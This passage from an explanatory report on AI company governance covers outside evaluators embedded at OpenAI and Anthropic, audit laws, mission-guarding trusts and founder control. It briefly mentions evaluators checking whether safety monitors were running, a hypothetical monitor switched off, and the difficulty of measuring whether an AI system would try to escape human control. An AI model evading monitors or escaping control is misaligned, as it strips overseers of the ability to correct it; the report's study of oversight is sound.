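| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees | Selected models, tests and records |
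| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce was due to start in early December, while Apollo hasn't given a starting date. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for signs of misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised.

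The rules about employees may weaken these reviews more than the redactions do. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The engineer would also have to be on an approved list before having a substantive conversation with the assessors, unless they involved OpenAI first. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

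Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with these evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whichever version is true, employees who have heard both have reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

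Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal models, the kind of model behind the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar danger, it could tell only OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce has some useful protections. It takes no payment, controls the text of its report apart from the agreed restrictions, and will say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. It hopes for broader access in a follow-up assessment in early 2027.

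Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, however, and a bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own safety frameworks but does not require them to hire an auditor. Other state bills deal with outside audits more directly, including Illinois's SB 315 and two introduced in California in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer could use it as a defence if sued over an injury. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people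 a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require AI companies to use an auditor.

The EU goes further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching. The second exception is generous because there are so few evaluators.

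In the White House accord of September 2026, leading American AI companies made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor? | Does a bad finding stop anything? |
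|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company | Not by itself, but the European Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal and fine a company that refuses |
| SB 813, as introduced | The company, from a list of licensed bodies | No, the company only goes without a legal defence |
| AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | No |
| White House accord | The company | No |

In all four, the audited company can usually choose its own reviewer. SB 813 might even encourage developers, who would want the certificate for its legal value, to look for the body most willing to grant it, as issuers shopped among credit rating agencies before 2008. The Attorney General could withdraw a lenient body's licence, but probably only after something had gone wrong. The European Commission is the only authority in the table that could take a dangerous model off the market, and it would have to make that decision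 itself.

### Secrets, staff and false comfort

AI companies worry, with some reason, that evaluators will leak what they learn or take it to a rival. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Reviewers who work on site with company devices avoid much of this risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

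How much of a review should be published is harder to settle. McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's November report, arguing that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This may be true, but an outsider can't tell. Giving the full report to a regulator would help, because somebody with no stake in the company's sales could then judge whether it had hidden a trade secret or something embarrassing.

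Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed had even fewer people, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that staffing amounts to roughly half a year of one person's work.

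Instead of reading everything, a small team of embedded evaluators could make random checks, as the engineers in Gujarat did, if they chose their own samples without warning. An agreement that fixes the models, the time period and the employees in advance removes most of the advantage of random checks.

More money will help only slowly. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but many of the people it might hire have worked for AI companies or know people who do. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want would reduce the problem, but they would also shrink the supply of auditors, which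 their proposal needs to grow rapidly. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it isn't simply doing the company favours, but they can't show whether a more distant reviewer would have been tougher.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. An accountant can verify a company's cash because everyone agrees what cash is and how to count it. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Readers may therefore mistake a favourable report for a certificate of safety when it is one group's judgement. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

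Some claims are easier to check because the reviewer doesn't need to know how to measure a model's intentions. A reviewer can check whether a monitor was running, whether a company did the tests it reported, or whether it has repaired the flaws that METR and Redwood found. Clear answers to these questions would be more useful than an overall verdict that a company is safe, and the company would have a harder time advertising them as such a verdict.

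## Trusts, foundations and independent boards that guard a mission

An outside reviewer can discover that a company has switched off a safety monitor, but someone with authority over the company has to get it switched back on. In most companies, final authority belongs to the shareholders, who usually want profits. Some founders have therefore given part of it to a trust, a foundation or a special board whose job is to protect the company's purpose. These bodies may appoint directors, veto certain decisions or own the company outright. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such a body, but similar arrangements at older companies have a much longer record.

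### Whom the duty serves and who can sue

Directors and trustees owe two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty forbids them to use their position for their own benefit and requires them to act for whoever or whatever they serve. A director serves the company and its shareholders, and the trustee of a family trust serves its beneficiaries. Courts rarely second-guess a director who learned the facts and had no personal interest in the decision.

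A duty also needs somebody with standing, the legal right to bring a claim to court. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left property to a bishop to spend on whatever benevolent purposes he chose. The court struck down the trust because there must be "somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". If nobody has standing, a court will never penalise a breach, and the person who owes the duty has only conscience and reputation as reasons to fulfil it.

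| Form | Whom or what the duty serves | Who can enforce the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company and its shareholders | Nobody, unless the purpose is profit |
| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Shareholders, people the company affects and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Charitable trust or nonprofit | A charitable purpose | Mainly the state's attorney general |
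| Purpose trust (Delaware) | A stated purpose, with no named beneficiaries | Whoever the trust document names |
| Danish industrial foundation | The purpose in the founder's charter | Mainly a government authority |
| Special voting share | Depends on who holds it | The holder can enforce the share's rights, but others can rarely make the holder use them |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the three interests in the table. Delaware lets shareholders sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. The public can't sue, and large shareholders seldom object when a company favors profit. They can also vote to end its PBC status.

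A purpose trust can have the same weakness when the parties it is supposed to restrain can also enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic and certain groups of its shareholders may enforce the trust they helped to design.

A special voting share carries votes or appointment rights out of proportion to its economic value. The news agency Reuters created one when it sold shares to the public in 1984. The share let a group of guardians outvote everyone else if somebody tried to take control, and the company's rules barred any one investor from owning 15% or more. When the Thomson family wanted over half of the merged Thomson Reuters in 2008, the guardians waived the limit. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said the principles they guarded would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive alone. He may have been right, but the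 guardians of any struggling company could use the same argument to waive a limit.

### The argument for a guardian

The case for these structures goes roughly like this:

1. Owners who profit from a project will sometimes sacrifice its purpose for money.
2. Guardians with no financial stake are more likely to defend the purpose.
3. They have enough power to stop or replace managers who abandon it.
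4. They know enough about the project to notice when this happens.
5. They are willing to use their power even when that is costly.
6. So a project with such guardians is more likely to keep to its purpose.

Removing guardians' financial stake in a company removes one temptation, but also a reason to work hard. A company can tie its managers' pay to profits, but nobody knows how to tie guardians' pay to how much they benefit humanity. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, therefore call such guardians "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. Guardians may still care about their fees, their reputations or a favourite cause.

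Guardians also can't always use the powers they have. If they can only dismiss the chief executive, they will probably tolerate a lot of mission drift, because no single step seems worth a crisis. Smaller powers, such as a veto over one product, are better suited to drift, while abuse of power may call for a dismissal. Even guardians with the legal right to act may have to back down if staff or investors can leave in response.

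Guardians usually depend on the managers for information and often choose their own successors. A board that replaces each departing member with someone agreeable will become less willing to object, even if its powers stay the same.

The argument holds only if guardians have the right motives, power, knowledge and willingness to act. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time. In practice they are probably related, since a guardian without power has little reason to stay informed.

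### Danish foundations

Denmark has the best statistics on organizations that guard a mission. Its industrial foundations are nonprofits that control companies, usually because a founder gave them the shares. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300, of which about 400 matter economically, including those that control the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

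*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, compared with 38 for companies in general, so the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and industry. They also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family firms.

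| Foundation-owned companies | Compared with all others | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of closing or being absorbed in a given year | About 36% lower | No clear difference |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money, not debt | 11 percentage points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer, on weak evidence |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

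The score for long-term behaviour combines nine measures, including research spending, staff cuts and the length of loans. Foundation-owned companies differ very little from other companies on this score, and they did worse than other large companies on the part that covers investment. Their owners still paid attention to performance, since manager departures rose more after a loss than they did at other companies.

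About 30% of foundation-owned companies lasted beyond 40 years, against 10% of the others. Part of this gap arises because a founder may wait 30 years before handing over a company, and companies that fail sooner never get a foundation. But Thomsen and colleagues also found a gap among companies that had reached the age of 30. By 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone, against 80% of the rest, or about 1.2% and 5.2% a year. This gap is much wider than the 36% difference in the table, so much of it probably reflects the size and profitability of the companies that end up with a foundation.

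Even the adjusted differences may not be effects of foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues think founders probably choose this structure for companies that already plan far ahead, and they do not settle the direction of causality.

Foundation ownership doesn't seem to ruin profits. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. A later international comparison by Thomsen and David Schröder counted companies as foundation-owned if a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 10% of the votes, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022). *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University summary by Schröder's co-author, covers 28 countries and reports that foundation-owned companies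 scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and remained financially competitive. Such ratings depend partly on what companies publish about themselves, so they are weaker evidence of good conduct than they look.

The 2018 study has a larger limitation as evidence about missions. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations that put charity ahead of business, and for most of the rest, the mission was to preserve the company, which seldom conflicts with making money. The results are good evidence that people without a personal claim on the profits can look after a business. But a foundation-owned cigarette maker could do well on every measure in the table, so the results don't show that such people would withdraw a profitable product because it was dangerous.

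### The Hershey Trust

In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust to fund a school for orphans. He later gave it control of his company. Education Week (2002) reports that by 2002 the trust held about a third of the company's equity and three-quarters of its votes. On 25 July of that year the trustees announced that they might sell, because they had a fiduciary duty to diversify.

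The chewing gum company Wrigley offered about $12 billion for Hershey, and Nestlé and Cadbury together offered about $10.2 billion, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. The trustees would not have kept this money themselves, and most financial advisers would tell a school not to depend on one company. But residents of Hershey, the town the founder had built around his factory, feared for their jobs and protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court.

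Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from committing to a sale until he had heard the case. The trust appealed, arguing that Fisher had no authority to stop a lawful sale. Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, upheld the order for the appeals court and attached Morgan's opinion. Morgan had ruled that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision harms the public even if the trust deed permits it. He also had doubts about the decision itself:

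- The trust's income had exceeded the school's expenses in almost every year.
- The trustees had not explained why they couldn't sell some shares and keep control.
- The consultant who recommended selling did not know that Pennsylvania's rule on diversification exempted older trusts.
- Only four of the 17 trustees lived near Hershey, whereas until the 1980s all of them had.

The trustees gave up the sale in September. According to Komoroski, they settled out of court and voted against selling. The trust company's president said they had decided on financial grounds but acknowledged that they had to consider the injunction (Lawrence Journal-World, *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*). Morgan then ordered the trust to tell the attorney general promptly if it ever meant to sell control again.

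Hershey is the clearest case here of an outsider enforcing limits on a guardian, but it is debatable whether Fisher protected the mission. The trust existed for the school, while he acted mostly for the town and was also running for governor. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co losing money while preserving its trust* (2008), Hershey's shareholders had earned almost nothing over the previous five years, while Nestlé's had earned 19% a year. The company later recovered, and in 2016 its rival Mondelez offered about $23 billion for it.

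The founder had cared about both the children and the town without saying which should come first, so the trustees and the attorney general could each appeal to a real duty. The Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale* describes a proposed legal change that would have let trustees consider the community before selling a company. The change would have helped honest trustees but also given careless ones another excuse.

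The school's alumni association had less success enforcing the trust. It believed the managers were straying from the trust's purpose and complained to the attorney general, who negotiated reforms and later agreed to modify them. The association sued to undo the modified agreement. Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* reports that the trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing, and in 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed. Limiting standing makes sense because a charity that anyone could sue might spend its money on lawyers. But it left enforcement to one elected official, the attorney general, who has many other duties.

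The trust's later troubles suggest that more supervision would have been useful. Fortune (2016) reported that in 2016 the trust dismissed both an executive who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and its chief compliance officer, whose letter about bitter feuds inside the trust had leaked. The trust still had over two-thirds of its investments in Hershey, so it had never solved the problem that prompted the sale.

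### The Guardian's trust

The British newspaper *The Guardian* has belonged to the Scott Trust, in one legal form or another, since 1936. John Scott, the paper's owner, gave up the family's shares after his father and brother both died in 1932, because inheritance taxes could have forced a sale. The trust exists to protect the paper's financial and editorial independence forever. It appoints the editor and traditionally gives only one instruction, to run the paper "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore".

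In 1966 Laurence Scott, the chairman of the newspaper company, wanted to merge the loss-making *Guardian* with *The Times*. His cousin Richard Scott, who chaired the trust that owned the company, opposed the plan, and the paper stayed independent. The trust could afford to let it lose money because it had no outside shareholders to satisfy and other businesses covered the losses. In 2014 its company sold its stake in one of these, the car-sales business Auto Trader, for about £600 million.

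The Scott Trust did not protect everything it owned. In December 2024 it approved the sale of *The Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, to the start-up Tortoise Media, although journalists at both *The Observer* and *The Guardian* had gone on strike over the sale. The trustees could argue that the sale served their purpose, since *The Guardian* was the paper they had to protect. Neither readers nor journalists had a general right to challenge that argument in court.

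### Ben & Jerry's against its owners

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics, had a mission that could cost its owner money. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed on a board to guard that mission. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. The directors in the other nine chose their own successors, and Unilever had no right to dismiss them.

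This board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff. In effect, the board could object to the company's actions but had nobody to carry out its own decisions.

The arrangement lasted about 20 years without a public dispute. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. In May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive had added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel in some other way, and the board publicly disowned that promise.

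At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, whose licence the board had wanted to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The merger agreement let Ben & Jerry's seek an injunction if Unilever broke the terms, and the board sued within days. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond growers and to pay $5 million to human rights groups over two years, but the licensee kept his business. The board sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and silenced its statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

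In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum, the new owner of Ben & Jerry's, changed the brand's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. By January 2026 only Magnum's two appointees were left on the board.

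The former directors tried to challenge these changes in the existing lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). A week later, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quoted co-founder Ben Cohen, for whom the question was whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

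A right to sue is less secure if the other side can replace the people who would use it. Ben & Jerry's had a detailed contract and a board prepared to go to court, but a change to the bylaws removed that board. An agreement that barred the owner from changing the bylaws, or gave an outside body its own right to sue, would have been harder to get around.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can do too much, and not only give way to investors, as critics usually expect. They studied companies that take investors' money and let self-appointed people override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They know of only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Bosch and Patagonia, whose controlling owners have no such investors to override, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the mission mostly agrees with profit.

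Fried and Reiter start from the guardians' lack of incentives and accountability. Nobody can reward guardians for serving an open-ended mission or, in two of the three companies, dismiss them for serving it badly. Such guardians may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they want. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and the risk of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI | Anthropic |
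|---|---|---|---|
| What guardians control | Social mission and brand | The whole board, and safety decisions | The choice of most directors |
| Can investors remove them? | Not by design | No | Yes, with a large enough majority |
| What happened | The owner kept the ice cream in Israel and later forced the guardians out | They dismissed the chief executive in 2023, then had to take him back | No comparable crisis so far |

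After OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave if he did not return. Most of those directors lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers left later. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt to increase safety seemed to have harmed it (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). OpenAI has since reorganised, but *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains that its nonprofit still appoints every director and can block actions on safety grounds. Fried and Reiter therefore think a similar conflict could happen again.

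Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement for investors, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will be careful. They accept that this also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. In the terms used earlier for promises, the arrangement gives investors a way out, which they have most reason to take when the mission is costing them most. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that one or two AI companies with guardians would do society much good, since rivals without them would take up whatever those companies declined.

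Their warning is useful, but it rests on only two failures. Their account of Ben & Jerry's also points to a different explanation, which is that the directors were independent enough to challenge Unilever but lacked the power to win. Fried told Gioino that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", yet Unilever undid their most important decision within a year of its announcement. That is a reason to match a guardian's powers to its responsibilities. Making the directors easier to dismiss would not have fixed the mismatch.

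The harm to investors is hard to measure too. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about that time. Fried has disclosed that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the mission, which is described as "nonpartisan" in the company's articles and had focused on things like sustainable farming. But the mission in those articles also includes eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the directors had some basis for thinking it covered the boycott. When a mission is vague, both guardians who expand their role and managers who neglect the mission can be acting in good faith.

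Looking for crises also misses cases where managers dropped a plan because they expected a guardian to veto it. Ben & Jerry's may have had several such cases in its first two decades, besides the factory, but nobody can count them. A fair test would need records of proposals that managers changed or withdrew, which companies rarely publish.

### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's history shows how hard it is for a company to get a guardian for its mission after giving up control. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 and promised an ethics board, but never published its members' names. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI.

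Google ended the talks that year. It already owned DeepMind and was funding its research. DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company had written off a £1.1 billion loan. The founders would have had far more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Ben & Jerry's, despite its later troubles, got its board written into the merger agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

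Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. By 9 May, while that suit was still in progress, xAI had ended its own benefit status. The company did not announce the change, which CNBC reported from state records more than a year later. Musk controlled xAI, and it had no independent guardian whose consent he needed.

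## Founder control and the abuse of power

Elon Musk could end xAI's benefit status on his own because he controlled the company. The same control would have let him defend its mission against investors who wanted to drop it. Mission drift and abuse of power therefore call for opposite remedies. Protecting leaders from investors helps against drift, since investors who can dismiss them can also push them towards profit, but making leaders easy to dismiss helps against abuse. A company that gives its founders a majority of the votes protects them from investor pressure but leaves investors unable to vote them out if they abuse their power.

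### The argument for founder control

Founders usually keep control through unequal voting rights, known as a dual-class structure. The public buys shares with one vote each, and the founders keep shares with, for example, ten. A founder then has most of the votes with just over 9% of the shares. As a way to protect a mission, this depends on three premises:

1. Investors press a company for profit, even at the mission's expense.
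2. The founders care more about the mission than investors do.
3. They will go on caring about it.

If all three are true, the founders should be able to outvote the investors. Anthropic makes this case in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing, where it calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

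Investors mostly want profit, but they sometimes ask for more caution than the founder does. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes, but the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports.

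The second premise is often true when a company is young. But most founders also own a lot of stock, and many like being in charge. A founder who says the mission needs her in control may be right, but she might say the same if she only wanted power.

The third premise is the weakest, because it is a prediction about people whose wealth and influence are about to grow enormously. Even if all three premises hold, they only justify taking the power of dismissal away from investors. A trust, or another party without a financial stake, could still hold it.

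### A founder who changes

A founder may sincerely put safety first when she gets control, but five years later, with a rival close behind, believe that the mission requires winning by almost any means. She may still give the same speeches and not notice that her priorities have changed.

Outsiders would learn little from a founder's speeches, as some invented figures illustrate. If she has a 5% chance of changing each year, the chance that she has changed is about 23% after five years and 64% after 20. If 99% of unchanged founders and 90% of changed ones publicly reaffirm the mission, hearing her do so after five years lowers the chance that she has changed only from 23% to 21%.

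Sharing control among several founders helps if they change independently. With seven founders who decide by majority, the chance that at least four have changed after five years would be about 5%. But the founders of one company have the same rivals and grow rich at the same time, so they may well change together.

A sincere founder can foresee that she might later abuse her power, and should want someone to be able to stop her. Musk accepted this in 2025, when he said he wanted enough control over Tesla to keep it on a good course but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, which also develops AI, he has about 85% of the votes. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that it is nearly impossible to fire him without his support, and that shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock can't sue. At the expected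 valuation of $1.5 trillion, 3% would be worth $45 billion.

### Evidence from companies with unequal votes

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that founder control gets worse over time, even if it was a good idea at first. A founder's special talent matters less as the business changes, and she may grow old or leave control to an unsuitable heir. She can also sell most of her shares and keep the votes, so she bears less of the cost of her mistakes.

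Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who built the media company Viacom. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer walk, read or speak coherently. Investors who owned about 90% of the company's equity had no say in the matter. The parties settled, and he kept control without a court ruling on his competence. The founders of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when it went public with a structure that could keep them in control for 50 years or more.

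Founders rarely give up control voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company, and giving every share an equal vote would raise its value by $1 billion. Her share of the gain would be $100 million. If being in charge is worth $300 million to her, she will keep control, and the other shareholders will miss out on $900 million.

Two studies tested whether the value of these companies changes as they age. Both used Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

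| | Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* | Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | US companies, 1980–2019 | US companies, 1971–2015 |
| Young companies with unequal votes | Valued 14% higher than similar companies at the end of the year they listed | Valued 9% higher |
| As they aged | Valued lower than similar companies after about seven to nine years | Value fell 10% more than at other companies |
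| Switched to equal votes | About 20% within a decade | 15% of those that listed between 1994 and 2015 |

As Bebchuk and Kastiel would expect, Cremers and colleagues also found that value fell more sharply where the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake had widened. But they warn that unequal votes may not cause the pattern. Investors may accept unequal votes only from companies they are very excited about, and that excitement may later fade for other reasons. Kim and Michaely partly addressed this problem by comparing companies that had similar valuations when they listed, and still found a steeper decline. They also found that when companies announced a switch to equal votes, share prices rose by 4.4% at mature companies but did not change significantly at young ones. Investors seem to have thought that founder control had become a burden only at the older companies.

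Defenders of unequal votes can point to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ritter found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Investors also know the terms when they buy these shares, and 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class. But Ritter's figures cover only the first three years, when critics of permanent founder control also expect founder control to do well.

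None of these studies measures whether founders kept to a mission. A founder who delayed a dangerous product might lower the share price and so look like a bad manager. The studies better support the narrower claim that founders tend to keep control after the original reason for it has gone.

### Clauses that end founder control

A company can write an expiry date for founder control into its charter before it sells shares to the public. Kim and Michaely found that 66.2% of companies with unequal voting rights had a clause of this kind, but most were ineffective because the founders could avoid triggering them.

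| What ends founder control | How a founder can avoid it |
|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as the seven years that the review site Yelp chose | She can't, unless someone extends it |
| A transfer of her shares to an outsider | By not selling |
| A fall in insiders' ownership below a set level | By keeping just enough shares |
| Her retirement or departure | By staying |

Only 6.4% of the companies had a fixed end date. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's founder share instead lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

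Ending founder control on a fixed date may remove a good founder too. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore suggest that control should end after 10 or 15 years unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend it. This works well if the goal is a valuable company. In a company with a mission, shareholders would probably vote against a founder whose caution had cost them money, and might vote for one who had quietly abandoned the mission for profit. A guardian body with no financial stake would be a better judge, as long as the founder doesn't choose its members.

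An expiry date also offers no protection before it arrives. If the founder in the earlier example changes in year five and the clause takes effect in year ten, she has five years to do as she likes. Somebody needs the power to remove her for serious misconduct in the meantime.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

An ageing founder who refuses to give up control of a media company mostly harms its investors. Control of very capable AI could affect everyone else too, and OpenAI's founders worried about this when the organisation was less than two years old.

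By the summer of 2017 they had decided that their nonprofit needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold more than half of the equity. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He planned for the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, of whom he would appoint four.

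On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared that as the company made progress he would keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary". They disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because they thought a company on the verge of AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Since other structures were possible, they thought it was a bad idea to create one that would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

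Their argument treats a person's present intentions as weak evidence of what he will do with much more power, so it applies even if Musk was honest. That weakness is the difficulty with the third premise. The email also bears on the second premise, because in it they admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had kept them from objecting earlier. They also had doubts about Sam Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered to him and how AGI related to his political goals.

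Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he stopped funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. OpenAI (2024) published the emails while defending itself against his lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that Musk had refused to sign a contract making his control temporary. When asked what would happen to that control when he died, Musk had said that perhaps he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). An expiry clause would have been an easy way to test his promise, although a sincere founder might also refuse one for fear of who would take over.

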